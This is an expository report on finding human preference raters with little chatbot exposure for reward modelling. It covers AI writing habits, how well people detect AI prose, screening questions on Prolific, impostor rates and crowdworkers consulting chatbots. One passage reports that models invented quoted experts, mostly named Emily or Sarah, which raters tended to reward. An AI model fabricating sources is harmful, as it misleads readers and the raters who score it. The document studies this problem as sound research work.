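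The clearest sign that people tire of an AI habit comes from a study of research papers. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted the phrase "rather than" in papers on language processing. Its frequency rose from 0.134 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.993 in 2026, and it was higher still in papers that GPT models wrote from real titles and abstracts. Two of the researchers labelled uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate without knowing their source. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten from 2026.

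Raters nevertheless tend to prefer answers that use the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues found this in datasets of paired answers, some judged by people and some by language models. They conjecture that this kind of contrast makes a single answer look better, while its drawbacks build up over a whole text, where paired comparisons can't detect them.

Some arithmetic makes the conjecture plausible. At the 2026 rate, a 7,000-word paper contains about seven uses of the phrase. If each has a one-in-ten chance of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. This is close to the researchers' finding that about half of the 2026 papers contain a use that annoys a given annotator. A rater who meets the phrase once in a short answer has only a one-in-ten chance of being annoyed, which a small benefit could easily outweigh.

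However, repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the annotators saw each use separately, with only the neighboring sentences, and still objected far more to the recent ones. The uses that annoyed them also tended to disparage the rejected alternative more than the legitimate uses did, so how a writer uses the phrase seems to matter as well as how often. The two annotators, though, were researchers who already disliked the habit, and they seldom agreed on which uses were annoying.

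If people do tire of AI habits, screening out users would strengthen those habits, the opposite of the effect developers worry about. Users might be sick of headings and bullet points, while non-users might be impressed by their first neatly formatted answer. Kirk and colleagues observed people warming to one style and tiring of another within the same month, so whether people tire of a habit may well depend on the habit.

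A fairly simple trial could settle this. Researchers would randomly assign people to two groups and have both compare the same pairs of unlabelled answers. One group would then see answers in a particular style every day for a month, after which both groups would compare the pairs again. The result would translate directly into a reward model's scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds of picking A over B are e^(a − b), where a and b are the answers' scores, so the logarithm of the odds ratio between the groups is how much exposure changes the gap between the scores. If the unexposed group chose the formatted answer 50% of the time and the exposed group chose it 55% of the time, the odds ratio would be 1.22 and the gap would change by 0.20.

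An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 1,560 independent comparisons from each group, and more in practice because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Inconsistent raters would raise the number further by making a difference between randomly assigned groups harder to detect, though their inconsistency wouldn't create one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Their "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models. Dropping slight preferences would be a poor solution here, since a liking for bullet points is likely to show up mainly in those.

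People whom AI hasn't already influenced are hard to find. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving one group an assistant with a habit that no current assistant has, such as beginning every answer with a short question. Even daily ChatGPT users would be new to that habit. This trial would show whether exposure to a style changes which answers people choose, and in which direction, but not how much several years of chatbots have already changed people's preferences.

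## What frequent users notice that others miss

People who use chatbots a lot may learn to notice things in chatbot answers that other people miss. If so, users and non-users choose differently partly because users are more skilled, and a developer who screens out users loses that skill. The best evidence comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, in which Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer paid people to judge whether a person or an AI had written an article.

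### How the experts were found

Russell and colleagues started with five freelancers whose use of AI varied widely. Each read 60 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The readers labelled each article as human-written or AI-generated, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision, without being told which ones they had got wrong.

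Four of the five did little better than chance. On average they caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones as AI, and their average confidence was still 4.03. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, made two mistakes in 60.

To find more people like the fifth, the researchers recruited ten frequent AI users who had edited AI text and had a professional background in writing or editing. They tested these recruits on five articles that most of the original readers had misjudged. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the full set, where four of them reached the required 90%. These four and the original high scorer became the "experts". As a group, they caught 93% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones.

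The five experts then judged four more sets of 60 articles. The AI articles in these sets came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with every sentence paraphrased, OpenAI's o1-pro, and o1-pro with instructions to avoid the clues that the experts relied on. Across all 300 articles, the experts' majority vote was wrong once.

Selection raised the 93% somewhat, because the researchers chose the group partly by its results on those same articles. The later sets are a fairer test, and the majority vote got 239 of those 240 right. Some people clearly have this skill, but it's less clear that using AI gave it to them. Five of the eleven people with a lot of experience with AI writing qualified, compared with none of the other four. If five of these fifteen people had a talent unrelated to AI use, all five would fall among the eleven about 15% of the time. Russell and colleagues were looking for the upper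 limit of human ability, so choosing people by test made sense, and they accept that some people unfamiliar with AI may be good at this too.

The kind of use probably matters more than the amount. One of the four poor performers used AI every day, but worked in finance and operations and didn't use it for writing. Two of the experts used it daily and three only weekly.

The skill can also go out of date. One expert, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT daily, caught 28 of the 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but only 5 of the 30 by o1-pro and none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote to avoid the clues. The copyeditor took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

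### Newer evidence

No published study appears to have repeated this test with models released in 2026. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), the recent study that most directly contradicts it, reports that 1,054 people could not distinguish AI-written news fragments from human ones. It is a weak test because about 98% of the fragments came from AI and the newest model was GPT-4o. If participants' judgements followed the same proportions, only about 46 of the 2,318 concerned human writing, too few to detect a modest difference. The researchers asked people how familiar they were with AI but don't report whether that familiarity affected accuracy. Familiarity with fake news did correlate with better judgements (0.35), so readers seem to have differed in skill.

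Knowing the subject is apparently not enough to recognise AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on telling AI content from human work, describes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. Practice without the right background may not help much. In *TURING* (2026), accuracy rose by a negligible 0.1–0.2% as people worked through the texts, though their personal characteristics made a difference. The human raters in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) were fairly good at spotting AI-written survey answers, but the researchers think this was largely because respondents weren't trying to hide their use of AI.

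### The clues

Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the experts' explanations by the clues they mentioned. The table shows the six main categories. The percentages cover all the explanations, including those for human-written articles and those where the expert was wrong.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What experts associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words, such as "testament" and "crucial" |
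| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Repeated patterns, such as "not only … but also" |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Hardly any mistakes |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humor |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Sources who all speak in the same formal way |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation, or irrelevant detail |

The other readers looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions from them. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which particular words AI overuses. They also expected AI to make more grammatical mistakes than human writers, when it actually makes fewer.

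Identifying AI prose is of little use to a preference rater, because both answers in a pair usually come from a model. But a rater might mark an answer down for the features that identify AI prose, and the reasons differ by feature. Over-explaining is a fault even on first reading, while the word "testament" becomes tiresome only after a reader has seen it in many articles.

The quotations are the most serious case. When instructed to quote relevant experts, the models made people up. About 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's contained someone called Emily or Sarah, and only one of the five expert readers noticed the pattern. A rater who doesn't suspect that a source is invented may well score the article higher because it seems well sourced.

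### From noticing to preferring

Russell and colleagues asked who had written each article, not which was better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* connects the two questions, although its groups of readers differed in literary training and not necessarily in AI use. The study used Pangram, an automatic AI detector, to score the excerpts. Among readers with graduate training in creative writing, the odds of choosing an excerpt for quality were about 7.5 times lower at the top of Pangram's scale than at the bottom. General readers did not penalise excerpts that Pangram flagged as AI.

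The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on one author's complete works at a time. This reduced the share of AI excerpts that Pangram caught from 97% to 3%. The trained readers, who had strongly preferred human writing, now chose the AI's excerpt for quality about 58% of the time. They didn't know which excerpts were AI-written in either test, so they had probably been objecting to the prose rather than its origin. It is harder to identify what in the prose they objected to, because the extra training changed much more than a few stock phrases. The measured style features, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for only 16% of the link between detection and preference.

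People react to a text's origin when they know it. Molnar's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Americans judged the senders of messages such as an apology more harshly when they knew that AI had written the messages. But experience doesn't necessarily make this reaction stronger. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more tolerant of writers who had used it. A frequent user may recognise AI prose immediately and not think less of it for that reason.

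A reader who doesn't recognise AI prose may enjoy its polish. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people identified AI poetry correctly only 46.6% of the time and rated it higher than human poetry for rhythm and beauty.

Even specialists tend to prefer polished writing. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, took paragraphs from research papers published in 2022 and had GPT-3.5-turbo improve them. Twenty researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies language models, compared 200 pairs of original and improved paragraphs. They preferred the AI's version by 0.38 standard deviations for clarity and 0.26 for excitement. The preference was only 0.12 for authenticity and 0.10 for trustworthiness, and the trustworthiness result narrowly missed statistical significance.

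In interviews afterwards, five of the raters were generally negative about AI writing. Most had tried to guess which paragraph was the AI's, with little confidence or accuracy. Like the PRISM-X panel, they rewarded things one would not have expected from their stated views.

These raters probably knew far more than most people about how language models work, but Miletić and Falk don't report how much the raters used AI for writing, the experience that seemed to matter in the detection study. The researchers had also removed pairs with formatting cues or obvious traces of AI, so the raters had less to notice than they would in ordinary chatbot answers. A human author had supplied the ideas in both versions, so preferring the clearer one may be sensible.

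Experience can affect how people use a rating scale as well as what they notice. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), 77 crowdworkers scored replies from small, pre-ChatGPT chatbot models. The researchers showed some workers a reference reply with a score of 100 to test for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. When workers scored readability and coherence on the same screen, those who had talked to a chatbot in an earlier study averaged 80.40 with the reference and 48.01 without it. When the two questions were on separate screens, the researchers report the opposite pattern, with anchoring among workers who had no such experience (70.74 with the reference and 63.12 without).

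This result is mainly of historical interest. Each group of experienced workers had only five to eight members, and the separate-screen averages look like a mistake. On the single screen, the 18 workers without the reference averaged 58.92. Five of them were experienced and averaged 48.01, so the other 13 must have averaged 63.12. The same calculation for the workers who saw the reference gives 70.75. The researchers may have printed single-screen results as separate-screen ones. If they did, the reversal has little support.

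### Informed and unexposed preferences

The detection study suggests an objection to recruiting low-exposure raters. People learn from using AI assistants, so those who rarely use them may have less informed preferences rather than purer ones. A newcomer may think an article with four expert quotations is well researched, while someone who has edited a hundred such articles knows that the experts may not exist. The newcomer would presumably change their choice on finding this out, so it would be odd to call it their true preference.

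The objection even applies to some matters of style. A new reader may take "a testament to" as a considered judgement. A frequent user knows that the model writes it about almost anything, so it conveys very little about the subject. Frequent users who mark the phrase down are responding reasonably to evidence that new readers lack.

Learning to spot errors is different from growing used to a style. A rater who rejects an invented quotation can give a reason that someone else can check, while a rater who has come to expect headings may have no reason except that answers usually have them. Familiarity can also make people less critical. Someone who reads over-explained answers all day may stop noticing the padding, just as people in one of the month-long trials came to like a cold assistant they had at first disliked. The same person could easily become both better at catching false quotations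 and more attached to bullet points over the same year.

A developer could separate experience's effect on spotting errors from its effect on style preferences by varying errors and style independently. Suppose two answers look alike, but one contains an invented quotation. Non-users pick the other answer 60 times in 100, and frequent users pick it 80 times. Now suppose two answers have the same content, but only one has headings. Non-users split evenly, and frequent users pick the one with headings 60 times in 100. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, experience has raised the penalty for the false quotation from 0.41 to 1.39 and the bonus for headings from 0 to 0.41.

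Ordinary comparisons could hide that frequent users have grown fonder of headings. If the answer with headings also contains the false quotation, the formula predicts that non-users will pick it 40% of the time and frequent users 27%. Someone who saw only this pair would conclude that frequent users dislike headings.

Another test is to tell non-users that the quotation is invented and ask them to choose again. If they now choose as frequent users do, the frequent users' advantage was knowledge, and a developer could supply it by checking facts before raters see the answers. Raters' inexperience with AI assistants would then matter less. If non-users understand that the quotation is invented and still choose differently, the remaining gap is more likely to be taste.

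Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 for a list of clues and combined the lists into a guidebook, which they gave to language models. Non-users could read it before comparing answers. But the guidebook mixes errors with habits of style, and telling people that AI overuses a word may put them off the word itself. When the experts themselves mistook a human article for AI, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". In a preference task, the same suspicion could lead a rater to reject a good answer.

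Changing the model would also help distinguish the two kinds of learning. Raters who have learned to question quotations should keep doing so when a new model writes in an unfamiliar style, while those who have learned only one model's habits may do no better with the next than the copyeditor did with o1-pro.

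## Checking exposure on a paid crowdwork platform

Developers usually find low-exposure raters by asking candidates how much they use AI, on a platform such as Prolific, which supplied the raters for both PRISM studies. This works fairly well when non-users are common. When only 2.1% of candidates are non-users, as in the PRISM-X panel, half the selected sample can be users even if only a small share of users answer wrongly.

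### Finding candidates

Prolific gives researchers several hundred filters, such as age, first language and political affiliation, and shows a study only to people whose answers match. One filter covers AI use. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues used it to reach people who had told Prolific that they used ChatGPT (*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, 2026). A developer could presumably use it to reach people who said they didn't. Prolific also shows a live count of matching participants while the researcher sets up the study.

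The filter is only good for a first pass. Most answers are self-reported, and the platform requires only age and country of residence, so the filter misses anyone who skipped the question about AI. Answers also go out of date. Far more of the PRISM-X panel increased their AI use than reduced it, so an old "no" is more likely to have become false than an old "yes".

The filter also doesn't distinguish light users from heavy ones. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report that of 4,600 people who had declared ChatGPT use on the platform, only 65% said they used it at least once a week. A developer willing to accept light users would lose the other 35% by relying on the filter.

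Researchers can also write their own screening questions. On Prolific, they can put the questions at the start of the main task and pay people who don't qualify a fixed sum of at least 10p. Or they can run the questions as a separate short study and later invite the people who qualify to the main task. At the 10p minimum, finding one non-user in a pool like the PRISM-X panel would cost about £4.80, half of what it would cost at that study's £12 an hour. Researchers can't combine custom screening with the platform's representative samples, so they have to correct the mix of ages and backgrounds separately.

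### Writing the question

The wording of the question decides who counts as a non-user. In 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" and 49% said yes (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). Pew's 2024 question began "Have you ever used", and 33% said yes. Someone who tried ChatGPT twice in 2023 and gave up should answer no to the newer question and yes to the older one. So some of the 51% who said no in 2026 have read chatbot answers, and the share of Americans who have ever tried a chatbot has probably risen by more than the 16 points between the two figures.

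A developer who wants people with no direct exposure should use the older wording. People who tried chatbots and stopped have seen how chatbots write, and some may have stopped because they disliked the writing. Under the newer wording, these people would enter the sample as non-users, including any who dislike chatbot writing.

A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how much someone uses AI. In the Pew survey, 24% of adults used a chatbot daily, 10% several times a week and 15% less often. Accepting that 15% along with those who said no would raise the share of adults who qualify from 51% to 66%. Sehgal and Folk's team asked about a typical month and offered eight answers from "Never" to "Almost constantly", including "Once" and "Two or three times". With those answers, a developer could set a lower threshold than Pew's categories allow.

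How often someone uses AI now is a poor guide to their past exposure. Someone who now uses a chatbot twice a month may have started last week, or may have used one every day throughout 2024. Participants in the depression study also reported how long they had had their ChatGPT account, which helps a little. Asking when they used AI most, and how often they used it then, would help more.

The question should name several services. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 49% used some chatbot. So at least one in eleven of the people who answer no to a question about ChatGPT alone would be users of another chatbot. The question should also mention AI inside other products, such as LinkedIn's writing tool, and chatbots that people have used in paid studies.

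Finally, a developer should ask what people use AI for, since someone who only makes pictures has read little chatbot prose. Epoch AI, a research organisation, asks about use in the past week and lists purposes that include writing help, advice, technical help and making images. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, the effect also depended on what people discussed.

Asking people how much they know about AI is a poor substitute for asking how often they use it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) admitted only people who rated their knowledge of AI as very limited or basic and had no background in computing. That suited a study of how people understand language models, but people who don't know how chatbots work can still use them often.

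### How well answers match records

Voncken's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (2025), compared what people say about their ChatGPT use with their chat histories. Ninety-three people answered a survey, and 24 people donated a history exported from ChatGPT. Voncken compared the histories with the answers of 24 survey respondents, using the same categories for both.

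The survey and the histories roughly agreed on how much people used AI assistants. Time per session and activity on a typical day were similar in the two groups, and survey respondents reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories contained. The two sources agreed much less on how people used the assistants. Survey respondents were 54 percentage points more likely to describe their typical message as a short paragraph, while one-line messages were 42 points more common in the histories. The histories also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey, and coding and translation accounted for much of the difference.

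These results suggest that people remember long, deliberate sessions and forget quick questions. Voncken's literature review describes the same problem in decades of research on other technology, where short, interactive use was particularly easy to miss. This matters for screening because very light users may only ever have asked AI quick questions. Naming particular tasks, such as translating a sentence, might help them remember.

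However, the thesis is weak evidence about individuals. Voncken deliberately didn't link anyone's survey answers to their history, so two groups could match on average even if many people in them were wrong about their own use. The groups were small, and most participants came through one software company or Voncken's Instagram contacts. Since everyone who donated a history had used ChatGPT, the comparison can't show how often people who say "never" are right.

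Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues made a larger comparison, though of a narrower behavior. They surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers about whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes when asked directly. They also examined ChatGPT histories and Prolific work records donated by 408 other workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once.

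The surveyed workers and the donors are not directly comparable, because only about 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. But if those weekly users behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the survey sample had used ChatGPT on a study, nearly four times the share who said they had. The donors were younger and more often American, which may explain some of the gap.

Embarrassment doesn't seem to explain much of the underreporting. Most of the surveyed workers took part in a list experiment, which hides individual answers by having people report only how many statements on a list are true. Some lists included the statement about AI and others didn't, so the difference in average counts gives an estimate of the share of people for whom it is true. The estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different from 11.3%. If people had mainly been hiding their AI use, it should have been much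 higher. It seems more likely that they forgot, since even the donors had help from ChatGPT on only 1% of their submissions.

### Asking for chat histories

A developer who doesn't trust people's memories could ask for their chat histories. ChatGPT lets users export their conversations with the date and time of each message, so the developer can count how often someone has used it.

A donated chat history can prove that someone uses AI, but developers can't use donations to confirm that someone doesn't. A true non-user has nothing to donate, and someone who has used ChatGPT for three years can send the same empty reply by claiming to have no account. Even a nearly empty history doesn't prove that someone rarely uses AI, because they may have deleted conversations or used another service. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, 76.5% of the donors used some other AI service more than once a month.

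A rater who claims to use ChatGPT less than once a month can show the developer an account history with eight conversations from the past year. This is better evidence than the developer has about anyone who claims never to have used AI, which is a practical reason to set a low limit on use rather than exclude all users.

Many people won't share their histories. Of the 2,884 people who qualified for the original donation study, 767 (about 27%) completed it and donated a history. If light users agreed at the same rate, a developer would have to find nearly four candidates for each rater. The content is also private. In the depression study, about one conversation in eight concerned physical or mental health. A developer needs only the dates to check exposure, so it could ask for those and leave the messages on the person's own computer.

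### Why rarity makes false claims worse

Suppose that 2% of AI users say they are non-users to qualify for a study, and that all true non-users answer truthfully. The 2% is an assumption, as no published study appears to have measured how often people make this particular claim. If p is the share of non-users in the pool and f is the share of users who make the false claim, then the share of impostors among the people admitted is

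f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

The table shows the result for a pool of 10,000 people. It uses the rates of non-use in the PRISM-X panel, which were 19.4% in 2023 and 2.1% in 2025.

| Non-users in the pool | True non-users admitted | Impostors admitted | Impostors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 19.4% | 1,940 | 161 | 8% |
| 2.1% | 210 | 196 | 48% |

Users are equally likely to make a false claim in every row. The number of impostors only doubles between the first row and the last, but the number of true non-users falls by 96%. If 2.1% of the pool are non-users, keeping impostors below 10% of the sample requires that fewer than one user in 420 make a false claim.

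This would badly distort a reward model. In the earlier example, daily users chose a formatted answer 69 times in 100 and non-users split evenly. If impostors have the same tastes as daily users, a sample that is 48% impostors will choose the formatted answer 59% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula would turn this into a score gap of 0.37, compared with 0.80 for daily users alone. The developer would have paid to screen thousands of people but removed only about half of the effect.

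Some users will honestly forget a few quick questions to a chatbot and enter the sample, so f has to cover them as well as liars. Forgetful users are probably less of a problem, because anyone who can forget all their AI use is unlikely to have had much.

A looser threshold reduces the share of impostors. In September 2026, Sehgal and colleagues asked 500 of their survey participants how often they used ChatGPT, and 36.6% said less than weekly. If a developer accepted everyone in this group, and 2% of weekly users falsely claimed to belong to it, impostors would make up about 3% of the sample. The sample would contain more people with some exposure, but the developer would know roughly how much exposure they had.

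### Hiding what the study is looking for

People have a financial reason to give whatever screening answers will get them into a study. A rating session like those in PRISM-X pays about £10, while someone who fails the screening may get 10p. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data, says in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that human fraud remains a bigger problem in online surveys than chatbots.

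Researchers can reduce false claims by hiding which answer qualifies a person for the study. Prolific advises them to give the study a vague title and to mix the real question with irrelevant ones, such as whether the person owns a poodle or uses an electric toothbrush. Suppose that 20% of users would lie if they knew a study wanted non-users, but that only one in ten of them would guess this from a disguised questionnaire. The rate of false claims would then fall from 20% to 2%. In a pool with 2.1% non-users, the share of impostors among people who claim to be non-users would fall from 90% to 48%, which is a large improvement but still not enough.

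Some studies hide the subject of their screening survey, but *Disclose with Care* (2026) advertised its one-question screening survey as about AI use in job interviews. The advert said that eligibility depended on people's answers and on quotas, and that the study was about using or not using AI, so readers couldn't easily tell which answer would qualify them. This is much safer than inviting "people who don't use AI", though people who disliked AI could still have ignored the advert.

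Disguising what a screening question is looking for works slightly differently when the wanted answer is "no". Researchers usually look for people who do something, so respondents who guess at the wanted answer tend to say yes, which rules them out of a search for non-users. Careless respondents are the bigger danger. If the question is a list of apps with checkboxes, anyone who ticks nothing will look like a non-user. A developer should require a yes or no for every item and include some that nearly everyone can say yes to, such as having used a search engine in the past month, because someone who says no to those as well is probably not reading the questions.

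Prolific makes it harder for participants to retry screening with different answers. They can't see which of Prolific's own filters a study uses. They can delete an answer to a filter question, but can't enter a new one until their current studies have finished. For custom questions, Prolific's *Finding the right participants* explains how a researcher can automatically block someone who fails from re-entering with different answers. A separate screening study reveals even less about the selection criteria, because people invited a week later can't tell which of their answers led to the invitation.

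### AI text that reaches non-users anyway

People who truthfully say they don't use AI assistants still come across AI-written text. In the Pew survey, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so these summaries reach more people than chatbots do.

More than a fifth of non-users must read the summaries, though the survey's published results don't give the exact share. Even if all of the 49% of adults who use chatbots also read summaries, another 11% of adults must read them without using a chatbot. The true share of non-users is probably higher, since some chatbot users must skip the summaries.

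A developer could add Pew's question about AI summaries to the screening. Only 30% of adults said no to it, so at most 30% would qualify. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had read an AI summary, so people can't always report this kind of exposure even when a survey asks about it by name.

How much exposure to AI search summaries matters depends on what the raters will judge. These summaries are usually short factual answers, so they might accustom raters to brief, confident overviews, but they are less likely to make raters prefer flattery or offers of further help. No published trial appears to have tested whether reading AI text outside a chatbot changes which answers people choose, so for now a developer can say only that its non-users have little *direct* exposure.

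### Raters who ask a chatbot to choose

Someone who has passed the screening could still paste both answers into ChatGPT and ask which is better. The developer would then pay for a model's judgement and record it as a human's. Estimates of how often online participants use AI this way vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

Janet Xu, Simone Zhang and AJ Alvero surveyed about 800 Prolific participants, as Zulkey (2024) describes in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*. Nearly a third said they had used tools like ChatGPT to help answer open-ended survey questions. Their most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, and many said they turned to AI when instructions were unclear. The researchers promised that admitting AI use wouldn't affect eligibility for later studies, which may have encouraged honesty.

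*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* relied on keystrokes instead. In three Prolific studies with 928 participants between May and July 2025, a program flagged people who pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than their answer required. The researchers then checked by hand whether each flagged person could have typed the answer. About 9% submitted something consistent with AI help or with another person doing the work. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, so a check for poor work wouldn't have caught them.

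The lowest figure, 1%, comes from the donated histories. Sehgal and colleagues matched them with 712,930 Prolific submissions and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. The model agreed with a human coder on 88 of 100 submissions. The study has the widest coverage, but it would have missed any help from Gemini or Claude. Although only 1% of submissions were assisted, most of the donors had used ChatGPT on at least one study. They did so rarely, and the 5% of workers who used it most accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

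Preference rating is particularly hard to check because raters mostly click on an answer or move a slider, which gives a keystroke program nothing to measure. Prolific doesn't sell researchers an equivalent check for clicks either. Its check for language model use looks for signs such as pasting and switching tabs, and covers only free-text questions, according to Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* About half of the assisted submissions in the donated histories involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers. Researchers either didn't know about the assistance or didn't mind it, since they approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly banned AI and the researcher had made a decision on payment.

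A developer can tell raters not to use AI and explain why. Prolific cites research in which doing this reduced AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%. The developer could also ask raters to explain an occasional choice in their own words, referring to a detail in one of the answers, so that the free-text check has text to analyze. Because a few people account for most of the AI use, one confirmed case is a good reason to review all of that rater's work.

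True non-users should rarely ask a chatbot to choose for them. In the donated histories, each standard-deviation increase in a worker's daily ChatGPT use roughly doubled the odds that a submission involved AI help. If a supposed non-user does ask a chatbot to choose, the screening failed to exclude that person. If half the sample actually used AI assistants, however, the rate of AI-assisted submissions would be close to the ordinary rate.

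A program that completes the whole task without a person is a separate risk. Prolific has a check for this too, and its staff helped to test it in 2026. Retraction Watch reports that the check flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. The researchers then applied it to about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and flagged fewer than 1%, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdwork platform. The flagged Mechanical Turk responses seem to have come from crude scripted bots, because the answers were much worse than those that chatbots gave to the same survey.

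Prolific funded the test, and two of the researchers, including lead author Andrew Gordon, work there. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could complete such surveys undetected, declined to take part and objected that outsiders can't verify the results without access to the tool. The test produced no false alarms among 124 people, but with a sample that small the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. That would be enough to account for every response flagged at the 12 companies, which would mean there were even fewer bots. The test doesn't address people who consult a chatbot while doing the task themselves, which is much more likely to be a problem for a developer of this kind.

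### A rater can be unexposed only once

Rating exposes recruits to AI output, so a recruit with no direct exposure is, strictly speaking, suitable for only one session. The first few answers in that session are the least affected by that exposure.

Sehgal and colleagues report 101,954 active Prolific workers in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. If 2.1% of them are non-users, that makes about 3,500 people. Prolific tells researchers to expect 40–50% of eligible people to respond, which leaves 1,400 to 1,800 raters. At 46 answers each, the average in the first PRISM study, they would score only roughly 65,000 to 81,000 answers. That is about the size of that study's dataset, and the developer would then have to wait for new non-users to join the platform. The estimate is probably too high, since the 2.1% figure dates from September 2025.

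A limit of one session may be stricter than necessary. People's ratings of the friendly and cold assistants changed only slightly between sessions. However, the effect in the sycophancy trial appeared early, which is a reason not to rely on that result. A developer could set the limit by experiment, giving the same pairs of answers to new raters and to raters in their third or fifth session, assigned at random. It would then stop using raters once their choices begin to differ from those of new raters.

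Many recruits will already have had their first chatbot session in an earlier study before the developer finds them. The 408 workers who donated their records had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each. If only one study in a hundred involved a chatbot, the average worker would have taken part in about 17 such studies, even without ever using ChatGPT at home. Prolific has also begun to market experience as an advantage, and its *Product Updates* describes filters for people with good test scores on AI tasks or experience of particular kinds of study.

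A developer looking for inexperienced raters would have to recruit people who are new to the platform, or at least ask raters whether their earlier studies involved chatbots. But in the Stanford study, new workers were among the groups more likely to admit using AI on surveys. Prolific can use its own records to exclude people who took part in particular earlier studies, so raters don't have to remember them. Those records don't cover rating work on other platforms, so the developer has to rely on what raters say about it.

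## Who does not use chatbots in the United States

A developer who has already recruited the non-users on Prolific can still find many elsewhere. In the Pew survey of February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 51% of US adults never use a chatbot, compared with 2.1% of the PRISM-X panel five months earlier. These non-users are older, poorer and less educated than chatbot users, have different jobs, and tend to have a lower opinion of AI. Age is fairly easy to correct for, and much easier than attitudes to AI. A developer can weight the sample by age, which means counting some raters' answers more than others' so that the sample matches a population.

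Pew's survey is a good main source because its respondents didn't sign up through a website. Since 2018, Pew has recruited its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and it interviewed 189 of the 5,119 respondents by telephone. However, the response rate is only 3%, counting refusals and dropouts at every stage. People who avoid technology were presumably among the most likely to drop out, since most of the panel answers online. Pew adjusts its results for how often people use the internet, which should remove some of this bias. If any remains, the true share of non-users is higher than 51%.

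A developer who recruited by mail would face similar losses. Pew paid its panel $5 to $15 for a survey, and a rating session takes longer.

### Age, income and education

The table shows the share of each group in Pew's survey who ever use a chatbot.

| Group | Use a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% |
| Lower income | 41% |
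| Middle income | 49% |
| Upper income | 66% |
| White | 46% |
| Hispanic | 49% |
| Black | 49% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 70% |

Age makes the biggest difference. People aged 65 and over are more than twice as likely as people under 30 not to use chatbots. The income gap is smaller, at 25 points between families with incomes below about $51,900 a year and those with incomes above about $155,600 (adjusted to a household of three). Asian Americans use chatbots more than other groups, even after Pew accounts for age, income, education and gender. Republicans (49%) and Democrats (50%) use chatbots at about the same rate.

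In Pew's surveys, men's lead over women in having used a chatbot shrank from 11 points in 2024 to 3 points in 2026, when 50% of men and 47% of women had used one. But 27% of men use one daily, compared with 20% of women. A developer who admits only non-users would therefore get a fairly even mix of men and women, while one who admits anyone who doesn't use a chatbot daily would get slightly more women.

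Other surveys still show a gap between men and women. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 67% of men and 58% of women used AI in their personal lives in November 2025. The survey had only 1,090 respondents and asked about AI in general, which may explain some of the disagreement.

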